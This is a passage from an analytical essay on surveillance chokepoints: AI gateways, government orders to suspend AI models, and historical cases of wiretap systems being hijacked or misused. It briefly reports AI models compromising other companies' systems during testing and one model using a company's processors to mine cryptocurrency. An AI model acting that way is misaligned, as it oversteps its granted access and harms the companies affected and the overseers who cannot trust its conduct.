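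Companies can also refer users' conversations to the authorities on their own initiative. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies under which major American AI companies do this. The provider has custody of the conversations and, within the limits of the law, the authority to disclose them without a judge's approval.

### Orders to withdraw a model

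On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company turned off both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but thought the evidence showed only a narrow weakness that other public models shared.

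The government relaxed the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI had confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. OpenAI cooperated but objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

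A presidential order earlier in June had set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* says the National Security Agency would use a classified procedure to decide which models qualified, and the government would have access to them for 30 days before the developer gave them to other "trusted partners". The order does not define that term. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it.

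All of these actions concerned access to models. None required a company to read, copy or alter anyone's traffic, and none is evidence that the government has used an AI provider for interception. They do show that a government can make a provider change its service worldwide within hours while giving few reasons. The British developer's requests to Fable 5 would have failed that evening. A gateway with automatic failover might have sent them to another company's model, and the developer might not have noticed the government's order.

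### Which surveillance laws reach a gateway

CALEA probably does not require the operator of an AI gateway to build wiretapping into its equipment, because storing and processing text for an agent fits the act's exemption for information services well. The act also exempts equipment for private networks, which would probably cover a company's gateway for its own staff. The FCC's 2005 extension of the act might still cover calls through a gateway that connects a voice agent to the ordinary telephone network. The carrier that transmits any gateway's traffic still has to provide intercepts, but they would yield only ciphertext.

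A court may still order a gateway vendor to help with interception even if the vendor has no duty to prepare for it. A federal wiretap order can require help from communications providers and from any landlord, "custodian or other person". In 2003 a federal appeals court considered an order that made a car-services company let the FBI listen through a vehicle's built-in emergency phone. The court held that the law could reach such a company, but it rejected the order because the surveillance stopped the emergency service from working and the statute allows only a minimum of interference. By the same reasoning, a court could probably order a gateway vendor to copy one developer's traffic, which the vendor already decrypts. An order to alter a tool call would be much harder to defend as help with interception, though no court appears to have decided the point for an AI gateway.

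The Stored Communications Act deals with records that a company already has. It covers two kinds of service, those that let users send or receive communications and those that offer the public computer storage or processing. Panellists in the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many AI chatbots are probably both. Federal investigators seem to agree, since Stanford CIS (2026) found that an application for a warrant against OpenAI relied on the Act's provisions for both kinds of service and for customer records.

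A vendor-hosted gateway or a third-party router sells processing to the public, so it probably falls under the Act too. A company's own gateway does not serve the public, and investigators could approach the company with an ordinary warrant or subpoena. The Act also limits what a provider may hand over voluntarily, so users can be worse off when a gateway falls outside it. This limit applies to a processing service only if the provider is not authorised to access the content for other purposes, so customers might lose the protection if a router's terms let it mine their prompts for its own research. Perkins Coie's panellists raised a related constitutional problem, which is that a court might find that people who use layers of agents and outside plug-ins have no reasonable expectation of privacy, because so many companies may have access to their data.

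These definitions also matter abroad. Pervaiz (2026) traces how they shape Section 702, which governs American foreign-intelligence surveillance of people overseas, and the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control even if they store it in another country. If an American firm controlled the British company's logs, keeping them in London would not by itself put them beyond an American warrant.

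British law probably covers gateways more directly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the means to assist with interception or other surveillance. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the authorities still need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain anyone's data. The Act's definition of a telecommunications service includes helping to create, manage or store communications. Communications include signals "between a person and a thing or between things", which seems to cover a client's request to a gateway. A notice can apply to companies outside the UK and can require an operator to remove encryption that it applied itself, which a gateway already does with every request.

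The recipient may not reveal such a notice without the minister's permission. Apple stopped offering its strongest encrypted backups to new British users in February 2025, after press reports that it had received a notice, but it did not confirm this at the time. The lack of a publicly known notice to an AI gateway is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Agents also send gateways material that other services have tried to protect. If a developer asks an agent to summarise an encrypted chat, the agent may send the decrypted messages through the gateway. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) found that the treatment of such material had not yet come up in legal proceedings.

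### A checker that answers to the user

The provider, the employer or the state controls most of these checks. In the CircleID essay *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, the education technology founder Justin Philip Flores considers having a party that answers to the user check a model's output. Flores calls the obligation to be on the user's side a duty of loyalty. A duty of care is weaker and requires a company only to avoid harming the user.

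He argues against leaving everything to providers because they have poor incentives to look for their own failures. At least five US jurisdictions have written rules on what chatbots may output, and in each the provider judges its own compliance. He also points to three incidents in which Anthropic's models compromised other companies' systems during testing. The first happened in April 2026, and Anthropic discovered all three in late July, though the records had been on its own servers. At Alibaba, by contrast, an ordinary firewall detected a model using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

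Flores nevertheless recommends starting with the duty of care, because he thinks lawmakers are far from accepting the stronger duty of loyalty and the checking layer "has to exist before anyone can argue about who holds it". He discloses that he has written a proposed standard for such a layer, so he has an interest in seeing it built. Starting with care is risky because once every response passes through the layer, its operator already has custody of the responses, and users would be asking for loyalty from a company or agency with little need to grant it.

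The main objection to a loyal checker is that some users are dangerous. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes AI-assisted cyberattacks by attackers ranging from state services to lone individuals. An attacker who could choose the checker would choose one that approved everything. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledges that Anthropic's filters send some legitimate requests to a less capable model, but defends this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. These checks protect other people from the user, so the user must not be able to turn them off.

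That is a good reason for providers to keep some checks of their own, but not to give them all the checks. If a gateway replaces `lodash` with a hostile package, the user is the victim and has every reason to run a checker that would catch it. The provider could screen the request for misuse before answering, and the user's checker could examine the tool call before the client runs it. The provider could also tell the user when it has intervened and offer an appeal, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do to some extent, without letting the user overrule it.

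It is less clear who the user is. The British developer and the employer may want different things from a checker, particularly if it reports how the developer spends the day. Existing controls are mostly tied to the customer who holds the account. OpenAI, for instance, lets approved organisations use its models for cybersecurity work with fewer refusals, but the organisation must also turn this access on in its own workspace or project settings. If an outside firm ran the checker for the developer, the employer would not control it, but the firm would be a fifth company able to read the prompt, and a court could compel it too.

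## Wiretap systems taken over by outsiders

Intruders can command a chokepoint without the authority of some kind that employers, courts and governments need. A chokepoint is captured when someone uses it without the authority under which it was built, or for a purpose that authority doesn't cover. In at least four reported cases, outsiders have captured wiretap systems or stolen the records that go with them.

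| Case | Way in | What the intruders gained | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2004–2005 | Rogue software in telephone switches; who installed it is unknown | Calls on about 100 phones | Nearly seven months | Text messages failed to arrive |
| Google, disclosed in 2010 | A targeted attack on the company's own network | Reportedly, a database of surveillance orders | Unclear, reportedly months | Google noticed the attack in December 2009; the press reported the database in 2013 |
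| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Stolen credentials, an old flaw in Cisco equipment and other weaknesses | Call records, some private communications and material covered by court orders | Unclear; the break-ins took place over several months | US officials began investigating by mid-2024; the press reported it in October |
| FBI, 2026 | Access through a third party | Phone numbers of surveillance targets | Unclear | The FBI noticed abnormal activity on 17 February |

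### The Athens affair

For several months around the 2004 Olympics, unknown people tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the U.S. embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, technical documents and interviews.

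Mobile networks encrypt a call between the phone and the nearest base station, but the call then crosses the carrier's core network unencrypted. The intruders therefore attacked the switches in the core, and they needed only a few. Between 4 and 10 August 2004 they installed their software in three switches, before the Games opened on 13 August. They installed it in a fourth in October but did not use that switch for monitoring.

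Ericsson's lawful-intercept product for these switches consisted of a subsystem that copied calls and a separate management system that staff used to enter taps and that logged their entries. Vodafone had not bought the management system, which was optional, but it received the copying subsystem as part of a general Ericsson software upgrade that it installed in early 2003. From then on the switches could tap phones, although Vodafone's staff had no ordinary way to request a tap. Greece's decree on lawful-intercept procedures did not take effect until 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the rogue software removed.

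The intruders were harder to catch because Vodafone lacked the management system. That system normally lists the taps that staff have requested, while the subsystem in the switch lists the taps that are running. An auditor can compare the two lists, and a running tap that nobody requested suggests an intruder. Without the list of requests, Vodafone couldn't make this comparison. The comparison also works only if intruders can't control what appears on the lists. Even with both lists, an audit might have missed the rogue taps, because the intruders' software started them directly and stored the phone numbers in a hidden area of memory instead of the official register.

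The rogue software took considerable expertise to write. Carriers run telephone switches for decades without a break, so Ericsson designed its switches to accept changes while running. Each of the roughly 1,760 blocks of software in the switch has a small spare area for corrections. To patch a block, an engineer replaces one instruction with a jump to the spare area, which holds the new code. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 blocks. When a tapped phone made or received a call, the switch copied the call to one of 14 "shadow" mobile phones and sent text messages giving the location and other details.

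The intruders also hid their changes. Their software altered the command that lists active blocks so that it left out those related to interception. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also altered the command that prints checksums, the codes engineers use to confirm that software has not changed. If the intruders typed an innocuous command followed by six spaces, the switch turned off its transaction log and the alarm that should have sounded when the log stopped. The software totaled about 6,500 lines of code.

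On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and mistakenly disrupted the forwarding of text messages. The switch generated automatic failure reports, and Vodafone asked Ericsson for help. Ericsson's engineers examined the copies of programs and data that the switch saved at regular intervals. They found two areas filled with phone numbers, then the rogue code itself, and alerted Vodafone on 4 March. No check on wiretapping had detected anything in nearly seven months. The saved copies also let investigators work out which phones the intruders had tapped, and who had called whom and when.

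### Lost evidence in Athens

Investigators had much more trouble finding out who was responsible. The transaction logs might have recorded the installation, but Vodafone kept them for only five days because billing data needed the same disk space. In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and Vodafone had not kept the backups its own policy required. Vodafone also destroyed the visitor books for one exchange when a six-month retention period ended. They could have been very useful, because a state report found that the last person to access the exchange at the time of the failed messages had a visitor's badge.

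Vodafone also shut the software down too quickly. Its technicians isolated the code on 7 March, and the chief executive ordered its removal the next day. If the company had left the taps running, the police could have tried to locate the shadow phones and catch the people using them. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the shutdown almost certainly alerted the intruders. But according to their own timeline, the shadow phones made no further calls from 4 March, the day Ericsson informed Vodafone, so the intruders may have learned of the discovery earlier. Vodafone told the prime minister's office but did not directly contact the police or the independent regulator for communications privacy. The regulator fined the company €76 million in December 2006.

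When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody had established who ran the operation. An insider at Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, but there was no conclusive evidence of one. Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of network planning there, died in an apparent suicide on 9 March 2005, and investigators never connected his death to the operation. A Greek contractor had written much of Ericsson's switch software, so many people in Athens had the necessary skills. Another popular theory is that an American intelligence agency was responsible. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is also unclear how many of the calls the intruders listened to. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis adds that Vodafone's logging and procedures were severely lacking.

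### Google's records of surveillance orders

The Athens intruders wanted to listen to conversations, but the hackers who broke into Google in 2009 may have obtained a list of people whose conversations the American authorities wanted to intercept.

According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the company detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and concluded that it came from China. The attackers stole intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google thought one of their main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. In a statement reproduced in Krebs on Security's *Hack against Google prompts search giant to stop censoring Chinese search results* (2010), Google reported that the attackers seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but not the emails themselves.

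More than three years later, the Washington Post reported that the attackers had also reached a database with years of information about American surveillance targets, citing current and former officials. According to TechCentral.ie's *Aurora hackers may have accessed law enforcement targets* (2013), the database included thousands of court orders for monitoring suspects' email, along with classified orders against foreign targets under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The FBI and the Justice Department wanted Google's technical logs to assess the damage, which led to a dispute with the company. Google declined to comment on the 2013 report, and China denied being behind the attacks. How much the hackers learned is unclear, according to The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013).

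It is also uncertain whether the attackers went looking for the database. A Microsoft official, David Aucsmith, told a conference in April 2013 that the same attackers had searched his company for accounts under wiretap orders. He later said he was referring to media reports, not Microsoft findings, and Microsoft denied that the attackers had breached its network. The security analyst Jeffrey Carr thought the theft from Google was probably opportunistic because the group had attacked so many companies at once.

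The 2013 reports describe stolen records and do not show that the hackers used a wiretap. *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) quotes a stronger claim by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote at the time of the attack that the hackers had got into Gmail accounts through an access system Google had built to comply with search warrants. His claim is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that the hackers had not read any emails in the two accounts. The theft of the database is more plausible, though the evidence comes from unnamed officials. Such a theft doesn't require a built-in tap, because any company that answers surveillance orders is likely to keep a record of them.

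### What a spy learns from a target list

An intelligence service has a good idea of what its own agents say on the phone, but it is much less likely to know which of them the other side has discovered. A wiretap order against an agent's account is strong evidence that investigators suspect the agent, and they may obtain it months before an arrest. A former American official explained in the Post's report that people who know they are under investigation can destroy information or leave the country.

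A service could also use the list more subtly, by leaving an exposed agent in place and feeding investigators false information through the tapped account. It might take an agent's absence from the list as a sign that the agent is safe, but this would be risky because a list stolen from one company covers only the orders that company received.

A list of targets is also easier to use than recordings. It can fit in a small file, whereas someone has to translate recorded calls, identify the speakers and pick out the few useful minutes. Recordings are more useful for other purposes, such as spying on the Greek prime minister. Whoever tapped his phone probably wanted to know what he was saying, and a list of police targets would have been little help.

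Aucsmith said such a service could break into either the FBI, which he presumed would be difficult, or the companies that receive the court orders. Someone has since broken into the FBI. Aucsmith's retraction makes his account of what happened at Microsoft unreliable, but his reasoning is sound.

### The FBI's own records

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in a system that held surveillance data. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, the unclassified system stored the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace devices. Pen registers record the numbers a phone calls, and trap-and-trace devices record the numbers that call it, but neither captures what people say. The intruders probably obtained the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive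 Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also held personal information about the subjects of investigations.

A phone number doesn't always identify its owner, but a foreign intelligence service would recognise the numbers of its own agents. It could also use the data to map who talks to whom. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that the data could help a service decide whom to cut ties with or bring home.

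The FBI said the intruders got in through a third party. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. It is unclear how long the intruders had access or how much they copied.

The breach happened at the agency's end of the wiretap, where the government stores what carriers deliver. Even a carrier with perfectly secured switches has no control over the data after delivery.

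### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that broke into telephone and internet companies in the United States and elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal first reported the campaign in October 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group breached at least nine American carriers. Earlier press reports put the worldwide total at around 80 companies.

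The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. According to Route Fifty's *Salt Typhoon hackers exploited stolen credentials and a 7-year-old software flaw* (2025), the hackers accessed the personal communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

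The joint statement confirmed that the hackers had compromised networks at several carriers. Before that, it was not clear whose systems they had breached. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, took the Journal's story to mean that they had attacked an intermediary between the government and the carriers, which was plausible because carriers may hire outside firms to carry out intercepts.

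The role of the wiretap systems took longer to establish. In December 2024 a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had accessed the systems carriers use to comply with CALEA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The following month, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) still said only that public reporting suggested the hackers "may have targeted" such systems. It added that officials had not publicly disclosed the hackers' methods or which systems and data they had targeted.

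The FBI official would not say which foreign-intelligence systems the hackers had reached, but noted that CALEA systems also handle orders under Title I of FISA. These orders authorise electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, so the hackers could have found the names a Chinese intelligence service would most want.

Much about the campaign may never become public. Many of the breached systems did not log activity properly, so investigators had little evidence to work from. In December 2024, Jeff Greene of CISA said the agency could not be certain the hackers were out of the networks because it still did not know the full extent of their activity. A federal review body had begun to examine the hacks, but the Trump administration dismissed its members soon after taking office in January 2025, according to Route Fifty.

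### Did CALEA cause the breach?

The public evidence mostly suggests that the hackers did not enter through the wiretap systems. *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, reported a wide belief that they succeeded by exploiting the requirements of CALEA, the wiretap law, though that belief may not be about how they entered.

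The FBI official said the wiretap systems were not necessarily how the hackers got in at every carrier. At the two carriers for which there is specific evidence, forensic analysis showed the hackers exploring other parts of the network "before pivoting to the CALEA system and surrounding devices". Investigators have not published a similar reconstruction for every carrier, so the hackers may have entered some of the other networks through an intercept system.

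The known methods of entry were fairly ordinary. Route Fifty reports that the hackers used stolen credentials and a seven-year-old flaw in Cisco equipment. A senior CISA official quoted in Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) said none of the methods appeared new or highly sophisticated. The advice that American agencies and their allies issued to carriers that month supports this, since it included setting stronger passwords on Cisco devices and turning off Telnet, an old tool for controlling machines remotely. CyberScoop cites sources who partly blamed "slipshod security" at the carriers.

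The carriers' connections to other companies may also have helped the hackers. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a report in which the House Select Committee on China found that American carriers had routine links to data centres and equipment that may have been connected to three Chinese telecoms firms. American regulators do not allow these firms to operate in the country. The committee considers the links a possible route for the hackers but has not shown that they used it.

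CALEA probably made the breach more damaging, because it put the means of tapping inside the carriers' own networks, where a hacker could find it. But some of the losses had little to do with CALEA. Carriers keep call records for billing, so the hackers could have stolen those without any wiretap law. A carrier will also have some record of the court orders it receives, even if it has no built-in tap.

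It is harder to tell how the hackers obtained private communications. Nextgov/FCW's report on the FBI breach suggests that access to the carriers' systems, including those for lawful intercept, let the hackers target politicians' calls directly. The joint statement lists the compromised communications and the copied court-order material as separate losses and does not explain how the hackers got either. They might have used the tapping function or copied unencrypted traffic from equipment they already controlled.

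Schneier objects to mandated access, arguing that a technical capability works the same for good and bad users, so anyone who reaches it can use it. Athens is better evidence for this than Salt Typhoon. The Greek intruders used the built-in subsystem to copy calls, so they didn't have to write that part themselves. They still needed another way into the switches and great skill to hide what they had done. In both cases the built-in tap was a valuable target, but there is little evidence that intruders got in through it.

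### Weaknesses that no wiretap law created

Outsiders can also spy on phone users without touching a lawful-intercept system. Carriers around the world use a protocol called Signaling System 7 (SS7) to set up calls, deliver text messages and locate phones that are roaming on another network. Its designers assumed that only trusted carriers would have access, and it has weak protection against anyone else who gets in.

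In 2022 CISA commissioned an independent expert report on the problem, *U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022*. It covers weaknesses in SS7 and in Diameter, a newer protocol with a similar purpose. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) quotes the report's finding of "major structural vulnerabilities" and its warning that attackers could easily compromise American networks from anywhere in the world. CISA shared the report with other agencies and members of Congress but did not publish it. EPIC requested a copy in 2024, sued in 2025 and released the report on 19 November 2026.

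Attackers had already been using weaknesses in the phone networks. Senator Wyden's office (2025) cites a CISA official who told the FCC of many successful attempts to obtain the locations of American phone users without permission. The official said foreign surveillance also included monitoring calls and texts and delivering spyware to phones. So repealing CALEA might reduce what foreign spies can steal, but it would not make American phone calls safe from them.

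The 2022 report also doesn't explain how Salt Typhoon got in. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used SS7 to enter the American networks, although one said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. Even if every weakness in SS7 had been fixed, they could still have used the stolen credentials and the old Cisco flaw.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, argues that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress "ample time" to require security standards that could have prevented the hacks. That seems optimistic, because Congress would have had to pass a law covering carriers' security in general, and the carriers would have had to comply within about two years. But Wyden has a good point about the government's lack of power, since some officials told CyberScoop that they had no authority before the attack to order the carriers to act.

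## Wiretap powers misused by people who held them

The Athens intruders had to alter the software of a telephone switch before they could listen to anyone. People who already have access, or can pass for someone who does, have a much easier time. There are documented cases of employees looking up call records for private reasons, criminals posing as police officers, agencies searching their data for purposes the law doesn't allow, and network operators sending users somewhere they did not ask to go.

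### The Telecom Italia dossiers

In 2006 prosecutors began investigating the security department of Telecom Italia, Italy's largest phone company, over illegal dossiers. Giuliano Tavaroli, who had run the department, later testified that the football club Inter had commissioned him to spy on a former referee and on Luciano Moggi, the former general manager of its rival Juventus. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, he also testified that a Telecom manager had analysed phone traffic as part of the spying on Moggi.

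Some of Telecom Italia's call records leaked through Radar, an application at its mobile network, TIM. According to *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (2006), by the digital rights network EDRi, a magazine found that Radar could record sensitive information about millions of Italians. The application had a lawful purpose, but a flaw let people take records illicitly.

A separation case helped expose the system. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the wife confronted her husband with phone calls that showed he had been unfaithful. She could have learned of the calls only from the company's records, so a prosecutor in Rome started asking how she had got those. Prosecutors in Milan and the company's internal auditors also discovered the system, according to EDRi.

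Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected a company that appears to be Telecom Italia and found that it tracked what ordinary users did with the data but failed to track what its own IT staff did. The IT staff were best placed to extract records, and would have left the least evidence if they had done so.

The evidence here concerns call records, not the content of calls, although the press called this a wiretapping scandal. Marco Tronchetti Provera, Telecom Italia's former chairman, insisted that the company "does not conduct wiretaps" and described it as a victim, according to Fierce Network. In 2012, Italian courts were still considering whether he had commissioned the department's investigations (Blitz Quotidiano, 2012).

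A separate case in Naples was more closely tied to the lawful-intercept system. Police arrested two employees of the Telecom Italia office that serves the judicial authorities, along with a security guard. Police accused the employees of extracting the call records of people who knew nothing about it. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the company's security department, which had been at the centre of the earlier scandal, helped the police investigate.

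### Twelve cases at the NSA

Intelligence staff have used far more powerful systems for similar reasons. In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the US National Security Agency (NSA) about intentional misuse of its surveillance powers. The reply from the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) lists 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003. Two more investigations were open, and the office was reviewing another allegation.

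At least seven of the cases involved a spouse, a partner or a former partner. One woman suspected an affair after finding a foreign number in her husband's phone. She set the system to collect calls on that number, and it recorded her husband's voice. A man monitored his girlfriend's phone for about a month to find out whether she was involved with local officials. In a different kind of case, a member of the military searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn the language.

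The letter gives some idea of how each case came to light:

| What revealed the misuse | Cases |
|---|---|
| The employee's own admission or a polygraph (lie-detector) test | 5 |
| A review of audit logs | 4 |
| A witness | 1 |
| A report from the NSA's compliance office, which may have used an audit | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 |

The audits could catch misuse quickly. On his first day with access, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and a review found the searches four days later. But another employee monitored the phone numbers of nine foreign women from about 1998 to 2003, and was discovered only because a woman he was sleeping with told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls. The letter does not credit an audit with catching any of the seven civilian employees who worked abroad.

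The main failure was that staff could apparently enter a partner's number and start receiving results without first convincing anyone that they had an intelligence purpose. The system's automatic check protected only Americans. When one employee searched for his own home number and his foreign girlfriend's number in 2004, the system blocked the first and allowed the second. The agency learned of this in 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph test.

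Discipline was often too late as well. Seven of the 12 employees retired or resigned before the agency could punish them.

### Forged emergency requests

Police can send a company an emergency data request when they need a customer's data immediately, for example to find someone whose life is in danger. These requests bypass some of the usual checks for legitimacy. Criminals have learned to forge them by breaking into the email account of a police department or government agency and writing to the company from there. In March 2022, Krebs on Security described this method as a highly effective way to get customer data from phone companies, internet providers and social media firms.

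By 2024, criminals were selling the means to forge emergency data requests. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies of a rise in criminal forum posts about these requests. One seller offered government email accounts and stolen subpoenas that a buyer could use to pose as an officer. Another offered to teach the technique for $100. Some forged requests claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company responded at once.

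The FBI describes a case in which a criminal sent PayPal a forged request for international legal assistance in a child trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it. The FBI doesn't say how PayPal spotted the forgery, but it advises companies to look for doctored signatures and for legal references that don't match the country the request supposedly came from. It also suggests contacting the sender and the originating authority. This works only if the company finds the authority's contact details itself, since a reply to a hacked account would go to the criminal.

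Authentication fails in these cases. A real government email address persuades the company that the sender is an official, and the claimed emergency discourages staff from checking further. PayPal's review worked, and the FBI learned of the wider trade from the criminals' advertising.

It is unclear how many forged requests succeed. Sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate, so one seller's claim to "own" government accounts from more than 25 countries may not be true. But some successful forgeries may never be discovered, because a company that accepts a good one will believe it has helped the police. The requests the FBI described were for stored customer information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, not for live wiretaps.

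### FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies may not target Americans, but they also collect the messages that targets send to Americans. The FBI gets a small part of the collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025, and its staff can search this data for an American's name, phone number or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to limit unrelated results.

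For years, many searches didn't meet this standard. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), improper searches included:

- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign;
- people arrested in connection with the civil unrest and protests of summer 2020;
- people suspected of involvement in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021;
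- members of Congress.

The FBI had a legitimate interest in some of these people, such as the Capitol suspects. But staff had no specific reason to expect the searches to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, which the rules then also allowed them to search for. They were using data collected to monitor foreigners as a general tool for looking into Americans.

Much of this was confusion rather than malice. Justice Department lawyers who audited the searches found "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. The software added to the problem by including Section 702 data in searches by default, so some staff searched it without realising. It also let them run a large batch of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could cause thousands of violations. The CIA and NSA required staff to explain in writing why they were searching for an American, but the FBI did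 not.

Through their audits, the lawyers noticed a rise in violations from about 2016 and reported it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the programme. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures, as carried out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches.

The first reforms did not stop serious violations. From 2019 the FBI made staff give a reason before they could see the results of a search for an American, but they could pick one from a menu, and the court questioned whether that amounted to a real justification. In 2021 the FBI changed the default so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, and began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and a reason in the employee's own words. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for nearly every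 search for an American, and a Justice Department audit of each one within 180 days.

The number of searches then fell sharply. The Inspector General's review gives the figures through 2024, and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, adds the figure for 2025.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
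|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of the increase in 2021 came from one investigation into foreign cyberattacks on American infrastructure, so that year's peak is misleading. Even allowing for that, the later fall is very large. The biggest drop followed the change of default and the new rule on batches, which suggests that the software's design had caused many of the searches.

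Compliance has also improved. Between April 2024 and April 2025, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as involving Americans and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard itself, and more than half of those were typing errors. In 18 cases the employee did not have enough facts to justify the search.

After searches fell, several officials told the Inspector General they feared that staff were now avoiding searches they ought to run and could miss a threat. Some employees reportedly spoke of "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for mistakes. But none of the staff interviewed said they were reluctant to search, and nobody had studied the reasons for the decline.

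It is also too early to call the problem solved. The review covered only one year under the new law, and the Inspector General would not conclude that the violations were "entirely in the past". The law required the full audits only until April 2026 at the latest, although the Inspector General wanted them to continue. The FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies.

### Redirected downloads in Turkey and Egypt

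The closest network precedent for harmful rerouting by an AI gateway involves devices that sit directly in the path of internet traffic. Internet providers use them to manage congestion or to show customers a notice about an unpaid bill. *Bad Traffic* (2018), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that someone was using such devices to redirect people in Turkey and Syria to spyware.

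When a user tried to download a well-known program, such as Avast Antivirus or the Opera browser, over an unencrypted connection, the device detected the request and sent back a message that the file had temporarily moved. The user's browser automatically followed the new address and downloaded a copy of the program bundled with spyware. As with the swapped `lodash` package, the user asked for something legitimate and had little reason to suspect the result.

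Citizen Lab found 259 targeted internet addresses over five months. That number undercounts the people affected, since more than a hundred Syrian users appeared to share a single address. Some of the targets seemed connected to the YPG, a Kurdish militia that the Turkish government was fighting.

In Egypt, similar devices redirected users to advertising and to web pages that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency, apparently to make money. During about 40 minutes on 3 January 2018, an internet scan received the advertising redirect from 5,443 of the 5,702 Egyptian addresses that responded. The researchers traced the redirects to the same network link where a device was blocking news and human rights websites, and concluded that one device was probably doing both. Egyptian law forbids telecoms providers to interfere with any part of a message.

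Encryption was the technical check that failed. Avast's website, for example, displayed the padlock of a secure page but delivered the program over an unencrypted connection. An encrypted download would have stopped the device from forging a reply. Encryption does not protect an agent's user from a gateway in the same way, because the gateway is one end of the encrypted session.

Citizen Lab found the redirects because the devices also responded to requests from outside the network. It sent a request for the Opera browser to every IPv4 address, and dozens of addresses on Türk Telekom's network returned redirects to spyware. The researchers later found that an operator could limit the redirects to traffic in one direction. If the operators in Turkey had done this, the scan would probably have detected no redirects.

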